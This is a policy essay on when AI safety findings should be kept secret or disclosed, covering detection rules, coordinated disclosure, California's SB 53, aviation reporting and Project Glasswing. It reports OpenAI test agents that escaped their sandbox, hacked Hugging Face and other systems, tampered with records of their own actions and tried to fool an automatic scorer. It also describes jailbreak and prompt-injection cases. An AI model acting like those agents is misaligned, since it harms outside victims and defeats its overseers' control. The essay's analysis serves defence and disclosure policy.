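In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers. The best known, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Users can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing a whole cipher is slow and expensive. Publishing the design also lets other experts look for weaknesses.

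The principle applies less well to detection rules, though people sometimes cite it against keeping them secret, because a classifier has nothing quite like a key. One random key is as good as another, so a key is easy to replace. A filter's threshold has a fairly narrow range of sensible values, and moving it changes how many harmless users the filter blocks and how many dangerous ones it misses. A good key is also practically impossible to guess, whereas people learn something about a filter from its decisions.

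The principle fits best when the rule depends on something a misuser can't easily change. A company that requires proof of identity before giving access to a restricted model can announce the requirement, because knowing about it doesn't give anyone the proof. The principle fits badly when the rule depends on an incidental habit that people would drop as soon as they heard about the rule, but it is still a useful design standard. A developer should ask how much protection would remain if the rule leaked tomorrow. If almost none would, the developer needs a second safeguard whether or not it publishes the rule.

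*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) also gives a mathematical argument against secrecy. Its example is a bank that decides on loans while applicants adjust their applications to look better. The paper defines the *price of opacity* as the bank's error rate when applicants must guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. If the bank misjudges 8% of applicants under secrecy and 5% under openness, the price of opacity is three percentage points.

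Keeping a lending rule secret can hurt the bank a lot, even when applicants guess the rule quite well. Many applicants aim just past where they think the cutoff is, so a small error in the guess can leave a large group on the wrong side, including people who deserved a loan. In experiments with real loan data, secrecy did the most harm to applicants with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from. Secrecy can also help the bank in some cases.

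*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies rules that change over time, with applicants who respond to a weighted average of past rules. In some settings, secrecy multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when applicants give more weight to old rules. At γ = 0.9, the factor is about ten.

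I would be cautious about applying these results to misuse of AI.

Shao and colleagues assume that some rule would judge everyone correctly even after they had adapted to it, but no such rule may exist for filtering dangerous requests. Much of the benefit of openness in the loan example also comes from honest applicants learning how to qualify. A developer can give honest users that benefit by telling biologists how to apply for access, without revealing the score that triggers the filter.

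### Why security teams share rules and fraud teams guard them

Teams that defend computer networks share many detection rules. They write them in public formats, such as YARA for suspicious files and Sigma for events in system logs, and anyone can download large collections. Fraud and abuse teams at banks and online platforms usually announce what they forbid but keep the exact triggers secret.

The difference is largely about who can reuse a rule. Thousands of organisations run the same software and receive the same malicious files, so one team's rule can protect all of them. A bank's fraud rule may depend on its own customers and records, which would make it much less useful elsewhere. Attackers also learn little from a published rule that recognises a malicious program they have already used widely, whereas any customer who reads a published fraud threshold learns what the bank will let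 through.

Both groups make exceptions. Security teams keep quiet about rules that are helping them follow a current intruder, and banks share some fraud patterns in closed groups. An AI developer has reasons to keep some rules secret and share others. The threshold on its own product resembles a fraud rule. A pattern left by a criminal group that uses several companies' models is closer to a security rule. The other companies need that pattern, so the developer should share it through a trusted network even if it can't publish it.

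### What outsiders need to know about a secret rule

If a rule is completely secret, outsiders can't tell how often it blocks harmless people, whether it treats some groups worse, or how much it misses. Other defenders can't reuse it and may spend months rebuilding it.

False alarms can be far more common than a developer's summary suggests. Suppose a filter checks a million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. If it catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 90 dangerous conversations and 9,999 harmless ones. The developer can truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate, even though more than 99% of the alarms are false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to a second check, but it would be worrying if the developer responded by closing accounts or calling the police.

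The developer can publish those error rates without revealing the threshold. It should also say what happens after an alarm and break false alarms down by group, since the rate could be 1% on average but 5% for people writing in their second language. It should be more careful about publishing miss rates. An attacker would learn little from an overall rate, but might use separate rates for each kind of misuse to find where the filter is weakest.

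| Information about a rule | Sensible default |
|---|---|
| Purpose, and what happens after an alarm | Publish |
| False-alarm rates, overall and by group | Publish, with the date and method of the test |
| Overall miss rate | Publish |
| Miss rates for each kind of misuse | Give to an independent reviewer; publish once the weak areas are fixed |
| How to appeal, and how often appeals succeed | Publish |
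| Exact thresholds | Protect while the rule is in use |
| Live patterns | Protect, but share with other defenders who can use them |
| Retired patterns | Publish, unless the current rule still relies on them |

Appeals matter more when the rule is secret, because they are one of the few ways to discover its mistakes. The person appealing needs to know roughly what the problem was, for example that the filter flagged several questions about toxins, but doesn't need the score. Appeals won't uncover cases the filter missed, because the people involved have no reason to complain. Only testing can find those, preferably by someone outside the team that wrote the rule.

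### Does secrecy buy only time?

Temporary secrecy may be all a defender needs. An exam has to stay secret only until the candidates have taken it, and a detection rule only until its replacement is ready. Critics of secret rules often say that secrecy only delays discovery, and there is good evidence that secrets don't last. Test questions leak, and Ghalme and colleagues mention a German project in which members of the public donated their data to help work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring agency.

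Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers take six months on average to learn a detection rule, with the same chance of learning it in any month. A developer that replaces the rule every three months then keeps it secret about 79% of the time, compared with 43% if it replaces the rule every year and 25% if it does so every two years. (For a period of *T* months, the share is (1 − e^(−T/6)) ÷ (T/6).) This assumes that attackers start from nothing each time. If the new rule is the old one with a slightly different threshold, they already know most of what they need, and the developer gains much less.

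An expiry date should therefore depend on how quickly outsiders learn the secret and how soon the developer can replace it. No single period suits every secret, as with unfixed weaknesses in a model. The date should also be moved earlier if the secret leaks. The natural date for a held-out test is its retirement. For a detection pattern still in use, it is when attackers have abandoned the method or other safeguards have made the rule unnecessary.

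When the date arrives, the developer should publish the rule or explain to a reviewer why keeping it secret still works. Under the invented figures, an unchanged threshold has only about a 2% chance of still being unknown to attackers after two years, so secrecy would by then mostly keep it from honest users and researchers.

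## Warning people about incidents and vulnerabilities

On 16 July 2026, three days after the break-in ended, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens (codes that let a program act for an account holder) and review recent activity on their accounts. The advice took up one sentence of its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Users could follow it in a few minutes without knowing how the intruder got in or what it was. Hugging Face itself hadn't yet discovered that the intruder was a group of OpenAI's AI agents.

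Incident guidance like this is the hardest kind of safety information to justify withholding. After an incident, some people are already exposed and can't protect themselves until somebody tells them, whereas a bad test score concerns harm that may never happen. The case for secrecy is also weaker than usual because whoever caused the incident already knows how. Publication might still help imitators, but they would learn very little from advice to change a token.

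### The warning and the method

A good warning covers what is affected, since when, how people can check whether they are affected, and what they should do. Engineers also need the method for causing the failure so they can build a fix, and some security teams need it to search their records for traces of an attack. Hardly anyone else needs the method, and a developer can usually give it to these engineers and security teams privately.

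Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, routinely warns people about a flaw without giving technical details. Under a trial policy announced in July 2025, it publishes a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw to the vendor (the company that makes the software). The notice lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. A company can also warn people before naming the flaw, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the encryption weaknesses they announced in December 2026.

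Even a short warning gives attackers information. If it advises people to turn off a program's file preview, attackers know to look for a flaw there. Whether the warning is worth that risk depends largely on how many readers can use it to protect themselves.

Suppose attackers are already using a flaw to break into 5% of exposed organisations each month. A public warning attracts imitators, so the rate rises to 8% for organisations that do nothing, while those that follow the advice are safe. If 60% follow it, attackers break into 3.2% of the original group each month. If 30% follow it, the figure is 5.6%, which is higher than it was without the warning. The warning reduces break-ins only if more than 37.5% follow the advice. This example uses invented numbers, but it shows why a warning should include something people can do, and why a vendor should make that step as easy as possible.

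### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure is the standard procedure for a software flaw that its finder can't fix alone. It usually has six steps:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw and works out which versions of the product have it.
3. They agree on a publication date. If several vendors have the same flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all.
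4. The vendor writes, tests and releases a fix.
5. The vendor publishes an advisory that names the affected versions and tells users what to install.
6. The finder publishes the technical details, often a few weeks later so that users have time to install the fix.

A disclosure deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry. Project Zero allows 90 days for a fix. If the vendor releases one in that time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details. CERT/CC publishes by default 45 days after the first report, whether or not there is a fix. It may publish later if the fix requires changing an established technical standard, because many organisations have to agree to the change.

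These periods are shorter when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, because only the defenders still don't know the method. Project Zero then allows seven days instead of 90. From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer that learns of active exploitation of a flaw in its product to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to reduce the risk.

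Coordinated disclosure handles one flaw at a time, and only flaws that somebody has noticed. OpenAI wrote in a technical report published on 26 August 2026 that its agents had compromised Artifactory, a program for storing software packages, in late June. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, on 6 July and restarted its hacking tests the next day. On 8 July, agents began to exploit a different, previously unknown flaw in the same program and used it to reach the internet.

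Publishing the technical details of a flaw can do damage even after the flaw itself is public. On 19 July, agents got deeper into OpenAI's systems by adapting a published attack on a recently disclosed flaw in Linux. If a company with OpenAI's resources still had a machine with that flaw, a small hospital could easily have one too. This is a good argument for publishing the technical details some time after the advisory, though one case isn't enough to determine how long to wait.

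### What changes when the flaw is in an AI model

A flaw found in one AI model may also affect other developers' models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues developed strings of text that got past the safeguards of small downloadable models, then tried them on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% of the time on Anthropic's Claude. The researchers told the companies before publishing. If they had told only OpenAI, Google would have had no chance to prepare before the attacks became public.

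Telling more developers increases the chance of a leak. If each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of leaking a report, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. The businesses that build products on these models also need to know, and there are too many of them to keep a secret. It seems sensible to give the method to the few developers who can change a model and send everyone else a warning.

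Some AI flaws are also very easy to reproduce. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues found that a one-line request could make ChatGPT output pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the customary 90 days. With most software, it takes skill to turn a summary of a flaw into a working attack, but anyone who read an accurate one-sentence summary of this method could use it. To be safe, a warning had to leave out the method and mention only that the chatbot might reveal personal data.

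That flaw had no complete fix either. The researchers pointed out that a developer can block one request, but the model still has the data memorised, so another request may extract it. The usual procedure relies on a fix arriving, so a firm deadline has the same drawback here as for a weakness in a downloaded model. The deadline should therefore apply only to the warning. When it expires, the finder and the developers can decide separately whether to disclose the method, based on evidence of whether attackers already have it and whether other safeguards have reduced the danger.

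### Longpre's proposals and what has happened since

The main proposal for adapting this system to AI is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and more than 30 colleagues from computer security, machine learning, law and policy. They use "flaw" more broadly than security teams usually do, to include unsafe or discriminatory behaviour as well as ways to break in. Outsiders who found such flaws often didn't know where to report them. Some also risked losing their accounts or facing legal action, because a company's terms of service may forbid the testing that reveals a flaw.

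Longpre and colleagues made three proposals. Researchers should follow agreed testing rules and report flaws on a standard form that describes the system, how to reproduce the flaw and whom it affects. Developers should run disclosure programmes that accept all these kinds of flaws and offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. A coordination centre should pass each report to every developer and other organisation that needs it.

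Developers have partly adopted the second proposal. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered rewards in 2025 for general methods of getting past their biological safeguards, and in January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. But OpenAI's biological programme required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. OpenAI would learn about any flaw they found, but other developers with the same flaw would hear about it only if OpenAI told them. In Europe, the code of practice discussed earlier limits how long a company can delay publication by independent evaluators, usually to 30 business days.

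The proposed coordination centre seems to have made the least progress. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre to share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. That is narrower than what Longpre and colleagues wanted, since a model that gives dangerous medical advice isn't a security threat in the usual sense. Without the centre they wanted, a researcher who finds a flaw in six companies' models may have to fill in six reporting forms and negotiate six publication dates.

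### California's route for incident reports

SB 53 gives California a central place to report incidents, but only the most serious ones count. The California Legislature defined a "critical safety incident" as any of these:

- theft of, unauthorised access to or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
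- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these covers a near miss. A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

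Members of the public can submit reports through the same confidential portal, according to the Cal OES web page that links to it, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

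The public can't obtain the reports through public-records requests. The legislature feared that publishing them could endanger people or hamper efforts to deal with an incident. Officials may share the reports with the governor, lawmakers, state agencies or the federal government. From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The summary leaves out material on the same grounds that let developers redact their own documents.

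The reason for confidentiality is sound for a method and for the early days of an emergency. It is much weaker for a two-year-old incident with a complete fix, but the exemption has no end date. Companies may also be hard to keep anonymous when so few train models this large. If the office reports a single incident involving a particular kind of model, readers may guess which company it involved, so a cautious official may reduce the summary to a number.

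SB 53 doesn't require the developer or the state to warn the people at risk. An official who receives a report can warn them, but first has to recognise the danger from a short description. A better rule would make the developer submit a proposed public warning with each report, or explain why nobody outside the company needs one.

### What aviation keeps confidential

Supporters of confidential AI reporting often point to aviation. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send in accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA can't take away anyone's licence, and its staff remove names and other identifying details. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

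NASA then publishes the anonymised reports in a database that anyone can search. When a report describes a hazard that needs attention, such as a confusing runway marking, NASA alerts the people who can correct it. The secrecy protects the identity of the person who made the report, whereas SB 53 keeps the report itself secret and gives the public only a summary, so aviation is a poor precedent for that part of the law.

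Some evidence suggests that confidentiality brings in more reports. Denmark introduced a confidential, non-punitive reporting system for aviation in 2001. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, Danish air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year and filed more than 900 in the new system's first year. The number of incidents is very unlikely to have risen 60-fold, so most of the increase must have come from greater willingness to report.

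Confidentiality may not fully explain Denmark's results. Denmark also protected people from punishment for what they reported, and made it an offence not to report certain events. A controller who feared dismissal may have cared more about immunity than confidentiality. The Danish figures support the combination of measures, but we can't tell from them how much each one contributed.

The analogy with AI companies is also imperfect, because a pilot who reports a mistake risks losing a career, whereas a company mainly risks money and reputation. An engineer at an AI company who notices that a test has gone wrong is closer to the pilot's position. SB 53 gives some protection by requiring large developers to let employees who work on critical incidents report serious dangers anonymously inside the company. An independent body like NASA would also help, particularly with near misses that fall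 short of the legal definition. It could publish what happened without naming the engineer and, in minor cases, without naming the company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how many different people may need to hear about one incident. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The agents got out of the test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

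OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May its agents used six Hugging Face tokens that their owners had accidentally exposed online, and around the same time an internal team noticed an agent with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to the hacking test, but those on call advised that it didn't need to stop. OpenAI found no evidence connecting the May token use to the July attack, but the tokens' owners still needed to know that strangers could use their accounts.

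No disclosure rule could have made OpenAI warn people about an attack it hadn't noticed. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public the next day. Its public statement (OpenAI, 2026) named one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described the other as more capable and unreleased. It also explained that the agents had escaped through an unknown flaw in another company's software, which OpenAI didn't name until an update on 28 July.

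| Who needed to know | What they needed to know | When they could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| JFrog | That Artifactory had a serious flaw | 6 July, for the flaw found before the attack |
| Hugging Face's users | That they should replace their tokens | 16 July |
| Hugging Face | Whose agents had attacked it | 20 July |
| Other companies that use Artifactory | That agents had escaped through it | 28 July, from OpenAI's update |
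| Owners of accounts on other services | That agents had used their accounts | Individually; OpenAI was still notifying services on 28 July |
| Other AI developers | That agents had set up their own message board | 5 August |

OpenAI had a reasonable case for waiting a week to name Artifactory. It was still working with JFrog on a fix when it made its first statement, and naming it would have shown attackers where to look. Its delay in warning other AI developers is harder to justify. OpenAI first described the message board at a security conference on 5 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two weeks earlier, it could have advised other developers to check whether their agents were leaving messages for one another in shared storage, without revealing how the agents broke into anything.

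Other AI developers would probably have read the advice. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face's first post also advised other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff used GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, instead. The advice was useful to anyone who might be attacked next and gave the attackers little they could use.

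The full account took longer. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) noted that the timeline still lacked important dates, and Hugging Face published a detailed post-mortem. OpenAI's 37-page report came out on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement, along with a 91-page report by METR and Redwood Research.

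Investigations take time, and some early claims turn out to be wrong. OpenAI's July statement said agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already generate answers and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring system worked so they could fool it. The mistake did not affect the advice on tokens, which is a good reason not to delay a warning until investigators understand the cause.

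Disclosing that OpenAI had received an alert on 27 June would not have helped anyone carry out an attack, but it would have embarrassed the company. Safety therefore didn't justify withholding the date in July, but it was fair to wait if OpenAI hadn't yet confirmed it.

Some details stayed private after August. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents and included no code, while Hugging Face published lines of code from the attack. Leaving out the code seems prudent, since other companies might still have been running vulnerable versions of Artifactory. Withholding the prompt is harder to defend, because readers need it to judge whether OpenAI's instructions encouraged the behaviour, and it would probably be of little use to attackers. OpenAI didn't respond to Forlini's question about it. OpenAI also withheld the name of an organisation whose service the agents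 had used, calling it "Organization 1". This protects a victim's reputation and does little harm to anyone, provided that OpenAI has contacted the account owner.

The outside investigation also had limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their report covers 26 June to 13 July, so it leaves out the warning signs in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower early ones could give the public basic facts sooner.

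California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on these claims.

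If the figures are right, at least 53 incidents were not made public. How much that matters depends on what happened in them. An agent that broke a rule inside a sealed test put no outsider at risk, but if an agent used a stranger's password, OpenAI should have warned that person. A table of the incidents could give the date, whether the agent reached anyone else's systems and whether OpenAI had told the owner. That would largely show how much the nondisclosure matters, without describing any techniques.

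According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the lawsuit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab". That may well be true, but it strengthens the case for disclosure, because more companies could have used the information.

SB 53 would not have warned Hugging Face any sooner. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident would count only under the clause on deception. It arguably does, because agents tampered with records of their own actions and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deceit. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and that the episode didn't materially increase catastrophic risk. OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, so even if the clause applied, it would have had until 4 August to file a confidential report. The public would see the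 incident only in an anonymised summary in 2027, more than five months after the attack.

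## Whose safety counts

A developer that calls a finding unsafe to publish usually doesn't say whom publication would endanger. When OpenAI waited a week before naming Artifactory, the delay protected companies that ran the program and couldn't yet fix it. But companies that would have switched it off as soon as they knew kept running it for another week.

At least six groups can have a stake in one finding. They include the system's users and other people who are affected by its mistakes without ever using it. Operators of other systems may run the same model or connect to the faulty product. Developers have to repair the flaw and may face lawsuits over it. Governments worry about attacks on the country as a whole, and people in other countries may be just as exposed as people at home.

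Suppose a program uses an AI model to read referral letters and update each hospital patient's list of medicines and allergies. A tester finds that certain text hidden in a letter makes the program delete an allergy. An American company sells the program to 400 hospitals in several countries, and a fix will take two months.

| Group | With a warning, it could | Without one, it risks |
|---|---|---|
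| Users (doctors and nurses) | Check allergies by hand | Giving a patient the wrong drug |
| People affected without using the program (patients) | Repeat their allergies to every new member of staff | Serious injury, perhaps without ever learning that software was involved |
| Operators of other systems (pharmacies and insurers with the same AI model) | Test their own products for the same weakness | A similar attack later |
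| Developers (the software company and the model's maker) | Fix the flaw | Lawsuits over harm they could have prevented |
| National security officials | Alert hospitals and watch for attacks | An attack on many hospitals at once |
| Hospitals and patients in other countries | Take the same precautions as those at home | The same injuries, for longer if the warning reaches them late |

Patients have the most to lose but can do very little to protect themselves, while a nurse with a printed allergy form can protect a whole ward. Taking people's safety seriously therefore doesn't always mean telling them first. The developers can keep the hidden text to themselves, and the pharmacies and insurers could ask the model's maker to run the test for them.

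### Three positions and 400 hospitals

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about what to do. Suppose 300 of the hospitals have technical staff who can switch the feature off as soon as they hear about the flaw. The other 100 are small and have to wait for the fix. Each exposed hospital has a 1% chance of an attack during the two months, and a public warning would raise that to 3% by attracting imitators.

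| Choice | Expected attacks, 300 large hospitals | Expected attacks, 100 small hospitals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Public warning | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Private warning to the large hospitals | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One position is to minimise total expected harm, as the harm test does. On that basis a public warning is better than silence, and a private warning is better still. Even if the private warning were certain to leak after the large hospitals had acted, total expected harm would be no higher than with a public one. This position has the merit of counting everybody equally, including patients who never chose the software. But a public warning protects the large hospitals by tripling the risk at the small ones, and the total doesn't show who bears the harm.

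Another position is that people exposed to a risk have a right to know about it, whether or not their knowing reduces the total harm. A patient who knew might postpone a routine operation or bring a relative to remind staff of an allergy. Doctors accept a similar principle when they explain the risks of surgery, although some patients then refuse an operation that would have helped them. The private warning leads to the least total harm but does badly by this standard, because the patients and the small hospitals are not told.

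Nobody can tell thousands of patients anything in confidence, so honouring this right for one patient puts another in more danger. A narrower right is easier to defend. It would cover the existence of the risk, its seriousness and any useful precautions, but not the method. It would take effect by a fixed date, even if there were still no fix.

The remaining position gives priority to people who can't protect themselves. Anyone who counts an attack on a small hospital as more than 1.5 times as bad as one on a large hospital should prefer silence to a public warning. (With a weight of *w* for small hospitals, silence scores 3 + *w* and the public warning 3*w*, which are equal when *w* is 1.5.) There is a practical case for giving small hospitals special attention. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which spend very little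 on security and are unlikely to be ready for attackers who use AI. Murphy and Stone think a large share of companies can't invest and adapt in time, which the usual reasoning about attack and defence assumes defenders can do.

But if publication always gave priority to the weakest, the slowest organisation would determine when everyone got the information. If the small hospitals needed two years to install the fix, the large ones would spend two years exposed to a flaw they could have dealt with in a day. Withholding the information wouldn't make the small hospitals safe either, since they would still face the original 1%.

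It works much better as a rule about who gets help first. The software company could switch the feature off at the 100 small hospitals itself, remotely or by sending someone, and then warn everyone. If that worked, the expected number of attacks would be close to zero, and the patients could know about the flaw. This would cost the company some money, but that is a poor reason to call the warning unsafe.

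### What chemical plants had to tell their neighbours

American law has dealt with a similar conflict. Under the Clean Air Act, plants that handled dangerous chemicals had to file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency. Each plan included an off-site consequence analysis, which estimated what a worst-case release would do to the surrounding area. Lawmakers feared that terrorists would use these analyses if they appeared on the internet, according to EHS Today's *RMP Law Reduces Most Propane Rules*.

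As a result, the US Congress passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* in 1999. For up to a year, the public could see the analyses only in a form that hid the plants' names and locations. Officials kept access for their work, as did the people local governments relied on to prepare for and respond to accidents. The law also required the EPA to set up a system giving access to qualified researchers, including those from industry and public interest groups, who couldn't pass the analyses on. Officials who deliberately disclosed an analysis without permission could be fined but not imprisoned.

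The restriction didn't cover the executive summary of each plan, and if a plant published its own analysis, officials could share it too. Most plants also had to hold a public meeting within 180 days to explain what their plans meant for the area, though small businesses could post a summary instead. Neighbours could therefore learn about the danger while the government was still deciding what to put online.

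During that year, the law required the government to assess how much internet publication would increase the risk of terrorism and other crime, and how much public disclosure would encourage plants to prevent accidents. Shapiro and Siegel found this comparison of risks and benefits missing from the study of public map data.

The findings appear in EPA's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000), a summary of the final rule that shares the law's title. Public access would give plants a reason to make accidents less likely, but an online database would increase the risk of deliberate releases. EPA and the Justice Department accepted both conclusions and changed the form of access:

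- Anyone with photo identification could visit one of at least 50 federal reading rooms and read paper copies for up to ten plants a month, anywhere in the country. Visitors could take handwritten notes but not copies.
- People could also read the analyses for any plant that might affect the district where they lived or worked.
- The rest of each plan went online, without the details most useful for choosing a target.
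- Anyone could submit an address, online or by phone or post, and learn whether it might lie in a plant's danger zone.

The limit of ten plants a month would hardly affect a worried parent, but someone comparing 1,000 plants to find the deadliest target would need more than eight years. An attacker who had already chosen a nearby plant could still read its file, so the rule mainly made it harder to search for targets. An online database would have been an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

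The compromise limited public access, since a reading room is little use to someone who lives hundreds of miles away and the rule only encouraged local agencies to show people the files. Both assessments were forecasts, and EPA's summary gives no figures for either risk. Congress allowed for mistakes by requiring the president to re-evaluate the rule within six years and to publish the reasons if it stayed the same.

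The address search is probably the most useful part of the precedent for AI. EPA reports that people are far more likely to take an interest in chemical risks when somebody has interpreted the information for them. A similar service could let a hospital enter the name and version of a program and learn whether a warning applies, without seeing how the flaw works. Serving patients directly would be harder. People know where they live, but very few know which software their hospital uses, so the hospital would have to check and tell them.

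### Early warning for a chosen few

When a warning can't safely go to everybody at once, somebody has to decide who gets it first. Anthropic made such a decision on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected others to have similar models before long. It gave access to the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

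Glasswing restricted access to a model, not information about one. But the model's output was itself information about security flaws in software that almost everyone uses, and Glasswing's members could get it before anyone else. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a hash of the details and promised to reveal the details after a fix.

The argument for a small circle is that each new member might leak the information. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, expanding from 50 members to 200 raises the chance of at least one leak from about 39% to 87%. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, published on launch day, the software developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction.

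A small circle can also protect many people outside it. If Microsoft finds and fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital that installs the update benefits without being a member. Anthropic chose its partners largely on this basis. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 more members on 2 June, estimates that a major attack on most of the company's partners could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included organisations in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

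Choosing members by how many people they could protect is close to minimising total harm. The maker of a program for 400 hospitals would probably rank low under this rule, however badly the hospitals' patients needed protection.

Critics object that people outside the programme stay exposed, and Anthropic's own figures partly support them. The company wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The programme then had about 200 members, or at most one for every thousand who would need the tools. India's government was reportedly seeking "fair access" to Mythos. Prakash (2026) argued in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* that no country should rely on a private company's model for its national security, and thought India might be safer with more open-source resources.

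*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk 2026) gives some evidence about the effects of early access. It compares 13 Glasswing members with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the members more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 a month each, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. There was no measurable change in how many of the members' flaws attackers exploited, but exploitation is rare, so the data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate increase.

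Some of the benefit seems to have spread beyond the members. Independent researchers, who look for flaws in other companies' software and often earn rewards for them, had no access to Mythos. After the launch, those who had worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than before, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Mosk attributes this to researchers moving to software where they didn't have to compete with the model. Part of the fall in reports on members' code may continue an earlier trend.

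None of this settles the objection, because Mosk could observe when a company released a fix but not when a hospital installed it. Glasswing members had also found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, most of them still undisclosed, while the extra disclosures in Mosk's data come to only about 470 a month. Many people were therefore running software without knowing about dangerous flaws that a member had already found.

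Anthropic has since tried a compromise. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access to a model, and that giving people only its output, such as a patch or a security alert, is much safer. In August the company began building the model into security products on that principle and offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source software. This approach suits the small hospitals in the invented example well, because they have nobody who could use a powerful model but may be able to install a patch.

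A company that gives selected defenders an early warning should also say at the outset who will hear next and roughly when, so that everyone else can prepare or object. Such a head start can be short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards, on 9 June, less than three months after judging the model too dangerous for more than a handful of organisations.

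### What governments share across borders

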